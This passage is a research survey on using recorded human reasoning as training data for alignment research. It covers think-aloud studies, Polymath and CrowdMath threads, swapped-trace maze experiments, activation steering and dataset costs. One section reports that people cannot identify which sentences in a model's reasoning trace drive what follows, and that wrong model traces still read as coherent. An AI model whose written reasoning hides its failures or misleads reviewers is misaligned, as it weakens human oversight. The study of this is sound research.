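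Even a recording made while someone is thinking has gaps, because people leave well-practised steps unsaid. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this point, citing Ericsson and Simon. The skills a researcher has practised most may therefore be the hardest to find in the recording.

### People and models on the same problems

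Li and colleagues collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. They wrote 30 problems that need no special knowledge: ten story problems with a clear goal and method, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended case analyses. Participants recruited online solved randomly assigned problems aloud, and software transcribed the recordings. For comparison, the team took one trace per problem from each of 15 language models, 450 in total.

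GPT-4.1 then coded every transcript and trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or returning to an earlier one. It marked the passages where each element appeared and scored the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Longer texts tend to contain more of these elements, so the team adjusted the scores for length.

One problem concerns a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. A participant concluded in 285 words that the two friends communicate differently, and added that slow replies hurt because quick ones are reassuring. The model Olmo-3-7B reached the same conclusion in 744 words, but its text began with what it had to work out and then analyzed the situation as an outside observer would.

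The same contrast runs through the whole collection. Models scored higher on 25 of the 28 elements, and 67% higher on putting steps in order. People scored higher on awareness of their circumstances (by 21.6%) and of their own knowledge and limits (by 7.5%). People and models also differed in how their reasoning changed when the answer was wrong:

| Element (average score) | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
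|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Returning to an earlier step | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people answered wrongly, their reasoning became much less coherent, and some said they were bad at this type of problem. The models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent as usual when they answered wrongly, so a reader would have trouble spotting the failure. The clearest warning sign in a model's trace was a lack of checking.

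People kept track of their goals and limits slightly more on open-ended problems than on story problems, and checked their work about as much. Models did all of these things less on open-ended problems. Li and colleagues think this may come from training on problems with checkable answers. If so, models would monitor themselves least in work like alignment research, where records of people doing so could help most.

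These recordings would make poor training data, though. The study's scores imply that only about 38% of the human transcripts ended in an answer graded correct, compared with about 80% of the model traces. The grading may have favoured the models, since GPT-4.1 graded the answers and, for problems without a checkable answer, compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The participants were also not chosen for their skill, and the team did not train a model on the transcripts.

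Some of the gap may also close without human data. The team identified which elements tend to follow each other in successful model traces and turned that order into written instructions for each type of problem. With these instructions, the five most accurate models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while the five least accurate showed no reliable gain. A capable model may therefore have the necessary skills but not use them without such instructions. An alignment project could test written instructions like these before paying for recordings.

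### Fifty expert solutions against fifty model traces

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model reasoning as training data. Students, professors and engineers who had all competed in mathematics volunteered to write solutions to 50 competition-level problems from an online forum. The researchers asked them to document their thinking in great detail and told them not to imitate reasoning models.

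QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, attempted each of the same problems 512 times, and the researchers kept one correct attempt at each. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that did not yet produce long reasoning traces, on one kind of text or the other. They tested each trained model on 256 problems from competitions held in 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts per problem.

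| Training data | Examples | Average accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, rewritten by a model following instructions | 50 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
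| Version 4, rewritten by a model that also saw example traces | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions from a non-reasoning model | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The researchers revised the human solutions three times to make the reasoning more visible, but none of the revisions beat the first version. Version 2 had a heading for each phase, including "But wait..." for an obstacle or mistake. Version 3 added easy special cases, a teaching technique the team calls "going back to the first grade". Version 4 was based on a comparison with QwQ's traces.

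Du and colleagues think the main difference is the order in which the steps are written. A model might find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that the third equals them, and then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People usually solve the problem informally first and write it up afterwards, so they tend to state a conclusion before the steps that support it. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, such a write-up is an explanation after the fact, not a report of thinking. The result is therefore evidence against reconstructed accounts, but much weaker evidence about speech or notes that people record as they work.

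The team also had a model insert self-checks and reflection into ordinary solutions, but training on the edited versions worked no better than training on the originals. Training on QwQ's traces still worked when the researchers varied their length, correctness, difficulty and use of typical reasoning phrases. The researchers suspect the traces share some underlying structure but could not reproduce it by hand.

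Another possible explanation is that QwQ's traces were closer to text the model being trained would have written anyway, since both models come from the same developer. The human solutions improved when another Qwen model rewrote them, which fits this idea. Training a model from a different family on the same two sets would be a good control.

The experiment may also be better evidence about bringing out an ability than about teaching one. Twenty QwQ traces produced most of the gain in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the same data didn't help the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Twenty solutions can't contain much new mathematics, so the larger model probably already had most of what it needed. If records of alignment research are meant to teach judgments that a model lacks, they might need thousands of examples, and the content of those examples could matter more than it did here.

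### Predicting what people conclude after longer thought

Recording only what people conclude is one way to avoid the problems of self-report. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected 25,174 judgments from more than 800 people. The two tasks were Fermi estimation, which means working out a rough quantity from things one already knows, and judging whether political statements were true. People gave some answers quickly and others after more thought, and an algorithm had to predict the slow answers from many fast ones and a smaller number of slow ones.

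The researchers chose this set-up because a careful judgment can take hours, which makes a large dataset expensive, while quick judgments cost very little. But a careful judgment often depends on analysis or outside information that the quick one does not reflect. To fill this gap, an algorithm would need to do some of the reasoning itself. The researchers also concluded that their dataset had serious limitations and that a good test would take further work, so the results don't show how well the approach could work.

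For alignment research, this approach would mean collecting many first impressions of research proposals and a few considered verdicts. Even if this worked, the model would learn only the direction in which an expert's opinion tends to change, because the data would not record the reasons for the change.

### Traces from the wrong problem

So far, the case for recording thoughts has assumed that a model learns from what the steps say. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and the working of a search algorithm called A*. At each stage, A* expands the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

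$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ estimates the number still needed to reach the goal. The training trace lists each cell the algorithm considers, with both numbers.

For a second model, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but the trace in front of it described a search through an unrelated maze. A third model saw only mazes and paths. The team later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a language model that had already gone through general training, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in English. These are the shares of mazes each model solved:

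| Training text | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, long-corridor mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long-corridor mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped trace and path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

In the small models, training on swapped traces, which came from the wrong maze, helped as much as training on correct ones. With a different style of training maze, swapped traces helped far more. Accuracy on familiar mazes was 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can improve performance without meaning anything to a reader. They also trained on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, and accuracy fell and then rose again as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that consistency matters more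 than correctness.

The swapped models may do better partly because correct traces are hard to write. Every line has to fit the maze being solved, and a trace can run to thousands of tokens. Across the test sets, 36% of outputs from the correct-trace model in the table contained formatting errors, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart. A model that only has to write something that looks like a search may make fewer of these errors before it gets to the path.

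Qwen3-8B is the better guide to training on human records because it already knew a language, and the result mostly does not hold for it. Training on swapped traces did no better than training on paths alone, while the model trained on correct traces solved nearly all of the long-corridor mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the outcome as largely consistent with their main finding because swapped traces greatly improved on the model before this training, but training on paths alone improved on it just as much. On open, cave-like mazes, the model trained on correct traces solved 53.4%, fewer than the 61.5% solved by the model trained on paths alone.

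Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the same researchers, have since moved the test to word problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* uses computer-generated grade-school problems in which a program can check whether each step depends on the right quantities. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands per manatee gets the right total, but the program rejects it.

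The small models in this study trained on problems of up to 15 operations. For some models, the words in the opening sentences of the traces were jumbled. Because zeros are common in these problems, a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Trace in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
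| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

With swapped traces, the model did little better on problems with many steps than answering zero, and worse than the model that had no trace. Average accuracy doesn't show this harm because short problems are easy to solve without any working. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a trace matters for generalization, although a useful trace need not be a correct derivation. Jumbling the first 10% of sentences made them unreadable without reducing accuracy. Jumbling 30% cut accuracy on problems of 20 operations by almost half, though the model still did far better than the one with no trace.

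Training on correct traces also did not guarantee correct reasoning. The model trained on them gave invalid traces for 0.5% of its right answers on 15-operation problems and 31.6% on 23-operation problems. In about half of the invalid traces on the 23-operation problems, a reader could find the errors only by comparing the trace with the problem.

The models copied habits as well as methods. When the training traces calculated every quantity in the problem, including unnecessary ones, the model did too. On problems of 15 operations, it calculated an average of 2.5 of the roughly 2.7 unnecessary quantities. With concise training traces it calculated almost none, but this may partly reflect habit rather than judgment about relevance, because the training questions had always asked for the last quantity in a chain. When the researchers asked about a different quantity, the model sometimes calculated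 parts of the original chain that the new question didn't need. This happened in 3.7% of its correct answers on problems that originally had 20 operations, up from 0.4%.

The effect is small, but it suggests a risk for a dataset of research. If every recorded line of enquiry leads to the result the researcher published, a model could learn to reason towards that kind of result without learning to judge what a new question requires.

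### Which sentences a model depends on

A reader can also misjudge which parts of a model's reasoning influence what follows. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured this influence in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* by removing one sentence from a trace, keeping everything else, and having the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced the original. They turned off random sampling so that chance could not cause the change.

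They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on grade-school mathematics. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, of which exactly one had influenced it. Participants even saw how the target began after the deletion. They chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the popular answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract says 42%.)

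In one question, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to talk about what it should find first. Deleting the more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the distance, would not have changed the target, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself.

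This example also shows that the measure is limited, because a deletion can change what the model writes next without affecting its answer. These problems were so easy that the models solved all of them, and an argument in which each step relies on the one before might be easier to follow. People chose correctly 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. Levy and colleagues did not give participants human reasoning for comparison, so people may be bad at this task whoever wrote the text.

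Reviewers don't need this skill to judge steps, because they can see that a step is unsound without knowing whether the model used it. But someone who wants to change a model's conclusion by editing its written thoughts, as MIRI hoped operators would, has to know which thoughts to edit.

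## Records of research in progress: CrowdMath, Polymath and scientists' interventions

Most people in the studies described so far were working on problems whose answers somebody already knew. Researchers often don't know whether a problem has an answer, or which approach is worth another week of work. A few projects have recorded people working under this uncertainty, and one of the fullest records began as a blog post.

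### Polymath: a research problem solved in public

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together in the comments to find an elementary proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem states that on a tic-tac-toe board with enough dimensions, anyone who fills even a small fixed share of the squares must complete a line. The existing proof, from 1991, used advanced tools from other branches of mathematics. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers announced a solution within six weeks, and six professional mathematicians did most of the work.

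The comments are a record of experts' thoughts, written while they worked. Gowers thought they might be the first full account of how people solved a serious research problem, "complete with false starts, dead ends etc." The project's guidelines, quoted in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013), told participants that a thought could be tentative, incomplete or even incorrect, and that an ideal comment was a "quantum of progress". *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) notes that the rules also discouraged people from working alone at length without discussing their progress on the blog. That should have left less of the thinking unrecorded. Participants numbered their comments and referred back to earlier ones, which let Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) reconstruct how the comments were connected.

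The same rules probably changed how people worked. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues point out in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* that the guidelines favoured quick, small posts, while mathematicians more typically think alone for long periods. Participants were also writing for each other, so their comments are more like the notes that Relay's players left for the next person than like thinking aloud. The first project ended with about 800 comments, and Martin and Pease report that these can be difficult to untangle for newcomers and for anyone who has to write up the proof.

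Fifteen more Polymath projects followed, and six of them led to peer-reviewed papers, according to *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021). The other nine may provide equally useful data, because they could show how good mathematicians behave when a project isn't working.

### What the comments contain

Martin and Pease classified the comments from a smaller spin-off, mini-Polymath 3, in which 27 people solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 74 minutes. The problem starts with a finite set of points, no three of them on one line. A line turns around one of the points until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Participants had to show that the line can start in such a way that every point becomes the pivot infinitely often. This is how the 174 comments divided by main activity:

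| Main activity | Share of comments | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 33% | Tried particular sets of points, or looked for counterexamples |
| Conjecture | 20% | Guessed at properties of the process or at stronger statements |
| Proof | 14% | Proposed a strategy, such as removing the outermost points and repeating |
| Concept | 10% | Defined something new to reason with |
| Other | 23% | Clarified, cross-referenced or made friendly remarks |

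(The paper's introduction gives 24% for proof, but the shares add up to 100% only with 14%.)

A model that learned from the finished proof would be trained on little of the other 86%. It would miss, for example, a misunderstanding about the word "windmill", the problem's name for the process. Several participants pictured a sail that sticks out from the pivot in one direction, but the line extends both ways. The claim is false on that reading, and an equilateral triangle with a point in the middle appeared to disprove it. The group had to work out why a correct statement seemed to have a counterexample. Alignment researchers probably have to do this often, for example when two people mean different things by "deception", but they would rarely describe the confusion in the paper.

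These percentages depend on the judgment of two researchers. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) explains that they categorized the 147 comments in the original coding together, so there is no measure of agreement between them. The paper also applies a finer scheme, which splits comments into smaller units and records how each unit relates to the others, both as reasoning and as a move in a conversation.

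An Olympiad problem is also a poor substitute for research, because participants know that it has a solution and that finding it doesn't require advanced mathematics. Kloumann and colleagues trained a classifier to tell comments in the research projects from comments in the mini-projects. It was correct about 90% of the time, even when limited to features unrelated to the topic, such as grammar, politeness and hedging. People evidently write differently when they don't know whether they can find a solution, so a model trained on records of exercises may learn the wrong habits for research.

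The same study tested whether algorithms and people could pick out the Polymath comments that participants had marked as highlights. This was harder than telling the two kinds of project apart, though the algorithms still did significantly better than the baselines. The best algorithms did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. The text of a comment was a better guide than the reactions to it or the discussion before it. Experts on the problem might do better than the students, but a project that needs labels for important moments in research shouldn't assume that any trained person can supply them.

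There is much more material like this on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians that had hosted about 40,000 conversations by 2013. Martin and Pease found that people acknowledged and corrected an error in 37% of a sample of these conversations. Most questions were about extending or clarifying existing theory, and people seldom formed new concepts. In *Explanation in mathematical conversations*, Pease, Aberdein and Martin (2019) used online discussions to test six philosophical conjectures about how mathematicians explain things. They searched for terms that suggest an explanation and also examined a random sample of comments without them, which is a sensible precaution when extracting researchers' reasons by keyword. None of these studies trained a language model to reason from the comments.

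### CrowdMath: labels for each contribution

CrowdMath is a yearly programme that MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students, and the education company Art of Problem Solving started in 2016 in imitation of Polymath. High-school and undergraduate students work on a few unsolved problems, mostly in combinatorics and graph theory, in public forum threads with mentors. Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDMATH*, turned ten years of these discussions into a dataset. Their main labels describe what each post contributes:

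| Label | What the post does | Chains that include it (of 164) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Opens the discussion that leads to the first proof | 60 |
| Progress | Adds an idea, lemma or question that contributes to the proof | 28 |
| Question | Asks something useful | 42 |
| Answer | Answers an earlier post's question | 37 |
| Erroneous | Claims a proof that has a significant error | 16 |
| FindError | Finds an error in an earlier post's proof | 16 |
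| Proof | Completes the first accepted proof | 164 |

Two rarer labels cover improvements on a proof that the group had already accepted.

The annotators read each thread twice. On the first reading, they identified every new mathematical result and named it after the post that completed it. On the second, they labelled the posts, and each label names the result it concerns. Labels for answers and error reports also name the earlier post they respond to. A program then collected all the posts labelled with the same result and put them in order under the problem statement. Muckatira and colleagues call this a progress chain.

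One thread concerns a game in which players take turns changing the entries of a grid, and whoever completes a forbidden pattern loses. A participant claimed that with an even number of players, those in even-numbered seats could jointly follow a winning strategy from the two-player game. Another asked what would happen if one of those players didn't follow it. The first post is an example of Erroneous and the second of FindError. Together, the two posts include the reason a step fails, which PRM800K's labels do not.

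But there are few such exchanges. Almost half of the chains (81 of 164) have only one post, and the average is 2.7 posts, so much of the dataset is closer to a collection of short proofs than to a record of people working towards them. The dataset also leaves out false starts and abandoned ideas by design, because it includes only posts that contribute to a completed result. An erroneous post is included only if it was presented as a proof of something that someone eventually proved.

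### How far CrowdMath's annotators agreed

Two experts in combinatorics independently labelled all 298 posts from the 2024 discussions. Muckatira and colleagues compared the experts' use of six core labels (every label in the table except Start) and counted a match only if the experts also named the same result and the same earlier post. The experts matched on 294 posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89.

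For 278 of those posts, the experts matched because neither gave a core label. Only 20 posts received a core label from at least one expert, and the two experts matched on 16 of these, or 80%, with a kappa of 0.79. That is still good agreement, and two of the four mismatches may come from a slip in numbering the posts. The experts never disagreed about which post completed a proof. But 20 posts are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the 80% figure runs from about 58% to 92%.

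The 2024 discussions supply only five of the 164 chains. For each of the other years, a single annotator labelled all the posts, so nobody knows how far a second person would have agreed. Those years include 2016 and 2017, which supply more than half of the dataset.

The 278 unlabelled posts, which made up 93% of the discussion in 2024, also show roughly how much the chains leave out. Many were probably small talk or repetition, but the dead ends must be among them too. A project studying how researchers give up on an idea would need to use the original threads.

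### Testing models on the discussions

Muckatira and colleagues used CrowdMath to test six existing models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rather than to train one. In the first test, a model read the earlier posts in a chain and had to classify the next post as making progress, giving a result, containing an error or finding one. The best accuracy was 38.9%. A program that answered "result" every time would have scored 59.6%, because 164 of the 275 test posts were results. Muckatira and colleagues put more weight on a score that counts the four categories equally. The models did better on that score (0.33 to 0.42) than the program would have (0.19).

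The models may have scored low for reasons other than misunderstanding the mathematics. The annotators had read the whole thread and knew which findings it would produce. The models had only the earlier posts, and the prompt didn't specify which finding counted as "the result". When models misclassified a result as progress, about 30% of their explanations cited the post's failure to fully solve the original problem, which wasn't required. Another 17% cited the informal style of a complete argument.

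In 28% of the cases where a model failed to recognise a result, it labelled the post erroneous, usually citing a specific mistake. More than half of these rejected posts belong to chains whose results later appeared in peer-reviewed papers. A model trained to check competition solutions may reject informal arguments too readily, much as GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' study.

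In the second test, models chose the real next post from four candidates and were right 83% to 88% of the time. This was easier because the three wrong candidates came from other chains, often about different problems. A program that only compared vocabulary scored 56%. A harder version would use wrong candidates that another mathematician might have written at that point.

The errors on this test are more informative than the scores. In 38% of them, the models rejected the real post because it changed direction, for example by opening a new subproblem or bringing in an outside paper. This figure is rough, because there were only about 70 errors and Muckatira and colleagues sorted them mostly by keyword. Still, decisions to change direction are among the main things a model could learn from a record of research, and these models had the most trouble with them.

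### Scientists' interventions as training data

CrowdMath's participants talked to each other, whereas the scientists recorded by the company Autopoiesis Sciences worked with an AI system that searches literature, suggests hypotheses and analyses results. *Metacognitive Steering* describes how the company turned these sessions into data.

The useful moments were the scientists' interventions. A scientist might ask the system to challenge an assumption, reject a plausible explanation, or return to a result that the system had passed over. A language model sorted the interventions into six categories:

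- proposing or revising a hypothesis
- noticing a conflict between hypotheses or pieces of evidence
- changing strategy
- bringing an assumption into the open
- interpreting a result
- designing an experiment

The researchers refined the model's instructions by comparing its choices with a human-labelled sample. The record also includes which papers a scientist opened and how long they spent on a response.

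They then paired each intervention with an artificial alternative on the same subject but with a different attitude. In an invented example, a scientist writes, "This effect is too clean, so check the controls before going on." The alternative might be, "This effect is clean, so write up the controls and go on." The pair separates the decision to be suspicious from the topic of controls. As a check, the researchers measured how much the wording of each intervention overlapped with that of its alternative. The overlap was 3.6 times as high as in randomly matched pairs.

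The company did not use these pairs to retrain its main model, Kimi 2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. It used them to steer the model while it ran. A language model passes its intermediate results from layer to layer as long lists of numbers called activations. For each pair, the researchers recorded the activations $h$ under the scientist's intervention and under the alternative, and subtracted one from the other:

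$$\Delta h = h_{\text{scientist}} - h_{\text{alternative}}$$

Next they removed the part of the difference that all the pairs shared, since it might reflect only that someone had intervened. People wrote one side of each pair and a model wrote the other, which could confuse the results, but this step should also remove some of the difference between human and machine writing. Sorting what remained gave five usable directions. A separate analysis sorted the model's own activations into three states, which scientists later described as exploring, working methodically and challenging.

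When the steered model begins a response, a small controller reads its activations, decides which state it is in, and selects a suitable direction or a blend of two. During the response, it adds this to the activations at four of the model's 61 layers:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the chosen direction at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The company also trained a separate 32-billion-parameter model on the same data. This model processes the main model's output as it is generated and generates suggestions for it, much as the scientists had.

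For behavioural evidence, the company compared Kimi's work with and without steering on two tasks. In the first, Kimi researched how to improve a model's performance while it runs. Without steering, it sampled several approaches early and then mostly stayed with one. With steering, it kept switching for longer, and it examined one approach in depth before abandoning it for a stated reason. In the second task, Kimi had to design a rocket that lands using solid-fuel motors, which can't be throttled. The unsteered model soon settled on one way to recover the rocket, while the steered model kept several parts of the design open.

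Switching more often doesn't necessarily mean doing better research, and the paper acknowledges that the first comparison doesn't prove that every steered conclusion is correct. It also doesn't compare steering with a written instruction to keep exploring, which would be a much simpler way to get the same behaviour. Li and colleagues found that written instructions alone helped capable models on open-ended problems, so it is unclear whether the scientists' data added anything that such an instruction would not.

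The company then built a full research system from the steered model and the adviser. The system found eight vulnerabilities in BlueZ, the standard Bluetooth software for Linux, and an outside security laboratory reproduced them. This is the best-checked result in the paper, whereas the rocket has landed only in simulation. However, the company did not run the system on BlueZ without steering, so it is unclear whether the system needed the scientists' data to find the vulnerabilities.

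The dataset is proprietary, the paper doesn't give its size, and the company ran the behavioural comparisons itself, so other researchers can't check how much the records contributed. The method of collection may matter more to an alignment project than these results do. The records were a by-product of scientists using a tool for their own work. The scientists intervened mainly when they disagreed with the system or wanted something different, so the data is concentrated on points where their judgment differed from the model's. Such points are apparently common. *Metacognitive Steering* cites a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs by scientific AI agents, which ignored available evidence in 68% of traces and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%.

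### Reconstructing the reasoning from papers

Having a model infer the reasoning from existing papers would be much cheaper. *Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) did this for 3,819 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5 read each paper, picked the five to ten earlier works that contributed most to it, and described what the researchers took from each. It then wrote a short account of how these works led to the new idea.

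One entry covers Andes, a system that decides which users' text a language model should generate first. In GPT-5's account, existing systems maximised the total text generated per second, which isn't what users notice. Video streaming services already measured viewers' experience, including how long a video takes to start and whether it stutters. The Andes researchers applied the same idea to text, so that the first words arrive quickly and the rest at a steady, readable pace.

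This account recovers which ideas the researchers combined, what was missing from earlier work, and what kind of move they made. Liu and colleagues sorted such moves into 15 patterns. The most common, found in 24.2% of papers, was treating a specific limitation of earlier work as a reason to restate the problem. The second most common, at 18.0%, was borrowing from another field.

The account can't show whether the researchers thought of video streaming first, or tried three other analogies that failed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset captures how researchers justify a contribution, not how they discovered it. Medawar made the same complaint about papers, and a model that reads only the paper can't recover how the discovery was made. It may make the problem worse by filling the gaps with a plausible story.

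The quality checks don't address that problem either. For 77 papers whose correct predecessors the researchers knew, GPT-5 found 89.7% of those predecessors. That is a good result for identifying sources, but it is little evidence that the story connecting them is true. Experts reviewed only the cases where GPT-5 was unsure and other models disagreed.

Liu and colleagues also gave models the predecessors of a new paper and asked for ten research ideas. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced at least one idea that another model judged similar to the real one for 49% of 77 papers. But the list of predecessors reveals much of the answer. Someone given papers on text generation and on video streaming can guess that the idea is to combine them, whereas the Andes researchers had to think of looking at video streaming in the first place.

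*Sci-Reasoning* suggests that its dataset could train research agents but doesn't test this. In the closest test, by Gong and colleagues, advice drawn from finished papers did not help a model predict researchers' next decisions. That advice took a different form from *Sci-Reasoning*'s accounts, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to doubt the suggestion.

### Logs of AI agents doing research

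AI agents automatically leave complete logs of what they try. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, collected about 6,400 hours of such logs in Scientist World. Other agents had first turned 1,000 machine learning papers into small research tasks, each with a working version of the paper's method and a program that scores improvements on it. An average attempt took 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments, 3.7 revisions of the idea and six revisions of the method. The logs include failures and their measured results, which no human record in this section does on a comparable scale.

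Lu and colleagues trained a model on their records, which CrowdMath and *Sci-Reasoning* did not do. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to imitate the reasoning and final ideas in 1,000 examples from the logs, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas whose results they had already measured. To test only the quality of its ideas, they had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carry out the ideas on ten papers that Qwen3-8B had not trained on. On their scale, 0 matches the method in the paper and 100 is the average size of the score changes that leading models achieve.

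| Version of the small model | Median score of its ideas |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41 |
| After imitating the logs | 84 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 106 |

More than half of the improvement came from imitation, so records of research can apparently teach a model to propose better ideas, at least when a small model learns from records produced by leading ones. But ten papers is a small sample, and the average score rose from 51 to 90, a smaller gain than the median's. Lu and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on the same papers without the logs, so some of the gain could come from seeing more examples of the type of task.

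The logs record how AI agents do research, which may differ from how a good scientist would. If agents tend to ignore evidence or commit to an idea too early, a model trained to imitate their logs could learn to do the same. Reinforcement learning can correct some of this by rewarding the ideas that worked, but it relies on automatic scoring, which is available for every task in Scientist World but not for most alignment questions.

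### Records of alignment researchers

None of these projects was designed to record alignment researchers. Ought's Mosaic experiments recorded some people from the field, but mostly as they answered reading comprehension questions, so the trees show little about how those people approach their own research.

Alignment researchers also argue in writing on the Alignment Forum, where comments such as the objection to Ought's lock-in premise stay attached to the claims they dispute. As in Polymath threads, people raise doubts and answer them in public, and someone could label these discussions much as annotators labelled CrowdMath's. But a Polymath thread starts with an unsolved problem, while a forum discussion usually starts with a post that its author has already thought through, so the comments can show how other researchers test an idea but seldom how its author arrived at it.

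## What a dataset of alignment researchers' steps would cost and need

No project has systematically recorded alignment researchers at work on their own problems, so any estimate has to be based on other datasets. An item in this table is whatever each project counted, such as a step, a question or a decision.

| Dataset | What it records, and from whom | Size | Time or price per item | Agreement | Did a trained model do better on new problems? |
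|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's step labels | Annotators' judgments of grade-school solutions | 9,856 steps | None published | 92% on the first mistake | Barely |
| PRM800K | Labelers' judgments of harder mathematics | 800,000 steps | About 25 cents, at an assumed $25 an hour | None published | Yes, at picking correct solutions |
| Hard2Verify | Experts' judgments of olympiad proofs | 1,860 steps | 16 minutes | Three rounds of review instead | Test only |
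| Mosaic | Subquestions and answers from people in and around AI safety | About 50 hours | One to two hours a question | None published | No training reported |
| Ought's argument trees | Probabilities and reasons from judges who each saw one step | 2,722 judgments | None published | Often wide disagreement | No training reported |
| Break | Crowd workers' decompositions of questions | 83,978 questions | $0.40 | Experts judged 97.4% of a sample correct | Yes, at finding relevant text |
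| StrategyQA | Crowd workers' strategies for questions | 2,780 questions | $4 | Same strategy for 44 of 50 | Little; its plans were often wrong |
| Visible Thoughts | Paid writers' thoughts behind a story | One public run of 266 steps | $10 to $20 | None published | No training reported |
| Du and colleagues' solutions | Competition mathematicians' detailed reasoning | 50 solutions | Volunteers | None published | Far less than with 50 model traces |
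| CrowdMath | Students' forum posts, labelled by experts | 164 chains | None published | 80% of posts with a core label | Test only |
| ResearchTrails, by Gong and colleagues | Researchers' decisions, which a model extracted from code histories | 13,271 decisions | No new human recording | A model did the labelling | Yes, at guessing the next decision |

A step costs more when the person supplies more of the thinking, from cents for a verdict on a model's step to $10 or more for a written thought. People agree with each other well when the wording of a question or a simple solution leaves few choices, and less well on harder problems. The clear gains from training involve questions with known answers, except in ResearchTrails, where the model learned to guess what researchers did next.

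### The price of 1,000 recorded hours

Suppose researchers record work that would take them 1,000 hours in silence, and write or say one step for every five minutes of it. That gives 12,000 steps. A second expert then checks a sample. The cost is

$$C = w\,[H(1+s) + fNt]$$

Here $w$ is the hourly pay, $H$ is the 1,000 hours, $s$ is how much recording slows people down, $N$ is the number of steps, $f$ is the share of steps that the second expert checks, and $t$ is the number of hours each check takes.

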